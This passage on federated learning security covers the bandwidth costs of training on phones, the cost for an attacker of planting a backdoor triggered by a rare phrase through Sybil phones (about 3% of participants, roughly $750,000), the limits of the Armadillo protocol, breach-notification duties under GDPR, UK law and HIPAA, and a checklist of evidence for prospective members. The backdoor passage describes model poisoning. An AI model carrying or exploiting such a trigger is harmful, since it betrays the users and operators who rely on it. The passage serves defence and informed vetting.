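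Each copy of the model is 20 megabytes, so a round moves 40 gigabytes in total and the whole training run moves 20 terabytes. A phone takes part in half a round on average, so it transfers about 20 megabytes. The operator pays for the servers, the attestation service and outside reviews of the code.

A patient attacker with many genuine phones can still plant a backdoor for a rare phrase. In the RoFL experiments, the successful attacker controlled about 3% of the participants in each round. Matching that share here would take 30,000 phones, which would cost $750,000 if each phone costs $25, as Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed. A smaller share might also succeed, but more slowly. Users are also exposed if the operator itself attacks the processors.

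Armadillo removes the need to trust a chip for a much smaller model, of up to about 16,000 parameters. In a round, 1,000 phones would upload a total of 660 megabytes, which the server would verify in about 15 seconds. The operator would also need a committee of 512 clients that keep long-lived keys and stay available, which is difficult for phones. Because Armadillo assumes an honest-but-curious server, it doesn't stop a malicious one from surrounding a victim with Sybils.

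### Who is responsible for an exposed update

Privacy law applies to updates if they count as personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The European Data Protection Supervisor and its Spanish counterpart advise against assuming that updates are not personal data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) similarly warns in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies that updates may indirectly expose the training data. NIST's publications explain how to judge a differential privacy guarantee, but NIST sets voluntary standards and doesn't decide what counts as personal data under any law.

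A participant should therefore treat a single readable update as personal data unless it has good evidence to the contrary. The status of a masked update is less clear. In a 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people. On that reasoning, a masked update might not be personal data for a server that cannot remove the mask, but this argument fails if the server can use Sybils to isolate a victim.

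Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that decide why and how to use personal data are its controllers. Hospitals that make these decisions together are joint controllers and must agree on who does what. A contractor that runs the server on their instructions is a processor.

If an intruder copies a round of readable updates from the contractor's server, the contractor must tell the hospitals without undue delay. Under the GDPR, the hospitals must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely, and must tell the patients if the risk is high. British law sets the same 72-hour limit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU limit to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so members should check which version applies. American hospitals covered by HIPAA,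 the federal health privacy law, must notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach.

Seventy-two hours is too short to work out from scratch what an update reveals, so the federation should already have a leakage test for its current model and a record of each round's batch sizes, model version and mask state. The operator should also delete individual updates once it has combined them, so that a later intruder can't copy them.

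### Evidence to request before joining

Zorz observes that when asked about protection, vendors usually say that data is encrypted in transit and at rest. That leaves out who can see the data while a machine is using it, so a prospective member should ask about this first and request documents.

| Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| A diagram showing who can read an update at each step | "Encrypted in transit and at rest", and nothing about use |
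| A leakage test on the real model and the smallest real batch | Results for a different model, or only average scores |
| The total $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, what counts as one record, and where the noise is added | A value of $\varepsilon$ for a single round or step |
| The admission rule, who issues credentials, and the minimum number of clients in a round | The server's operator can admit clients or lower the minimum alone |
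| Poisoning tests by attackers who know the defence, with accuracy for each class | One figure for overall accuracy |
| The server's code, an independent review of it, and an attestation that matches it | Published code without proof that the server runs it |
| Software versions, and results of a rehearsed switch to the standby server | A standby that nobody has ever used |
| A contract covering audits, breach notices and what happens to the model when a member leaves | "The parties will cooperate", without names or deadlines |

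A hospital can refuse to join until it gets satisfactory answers, and it can ask its own staff to repeat the leakage test. A phone owner has no such bargaining power, so the operator has to publish the evidence and outside researchers have to check it on users' behalf.
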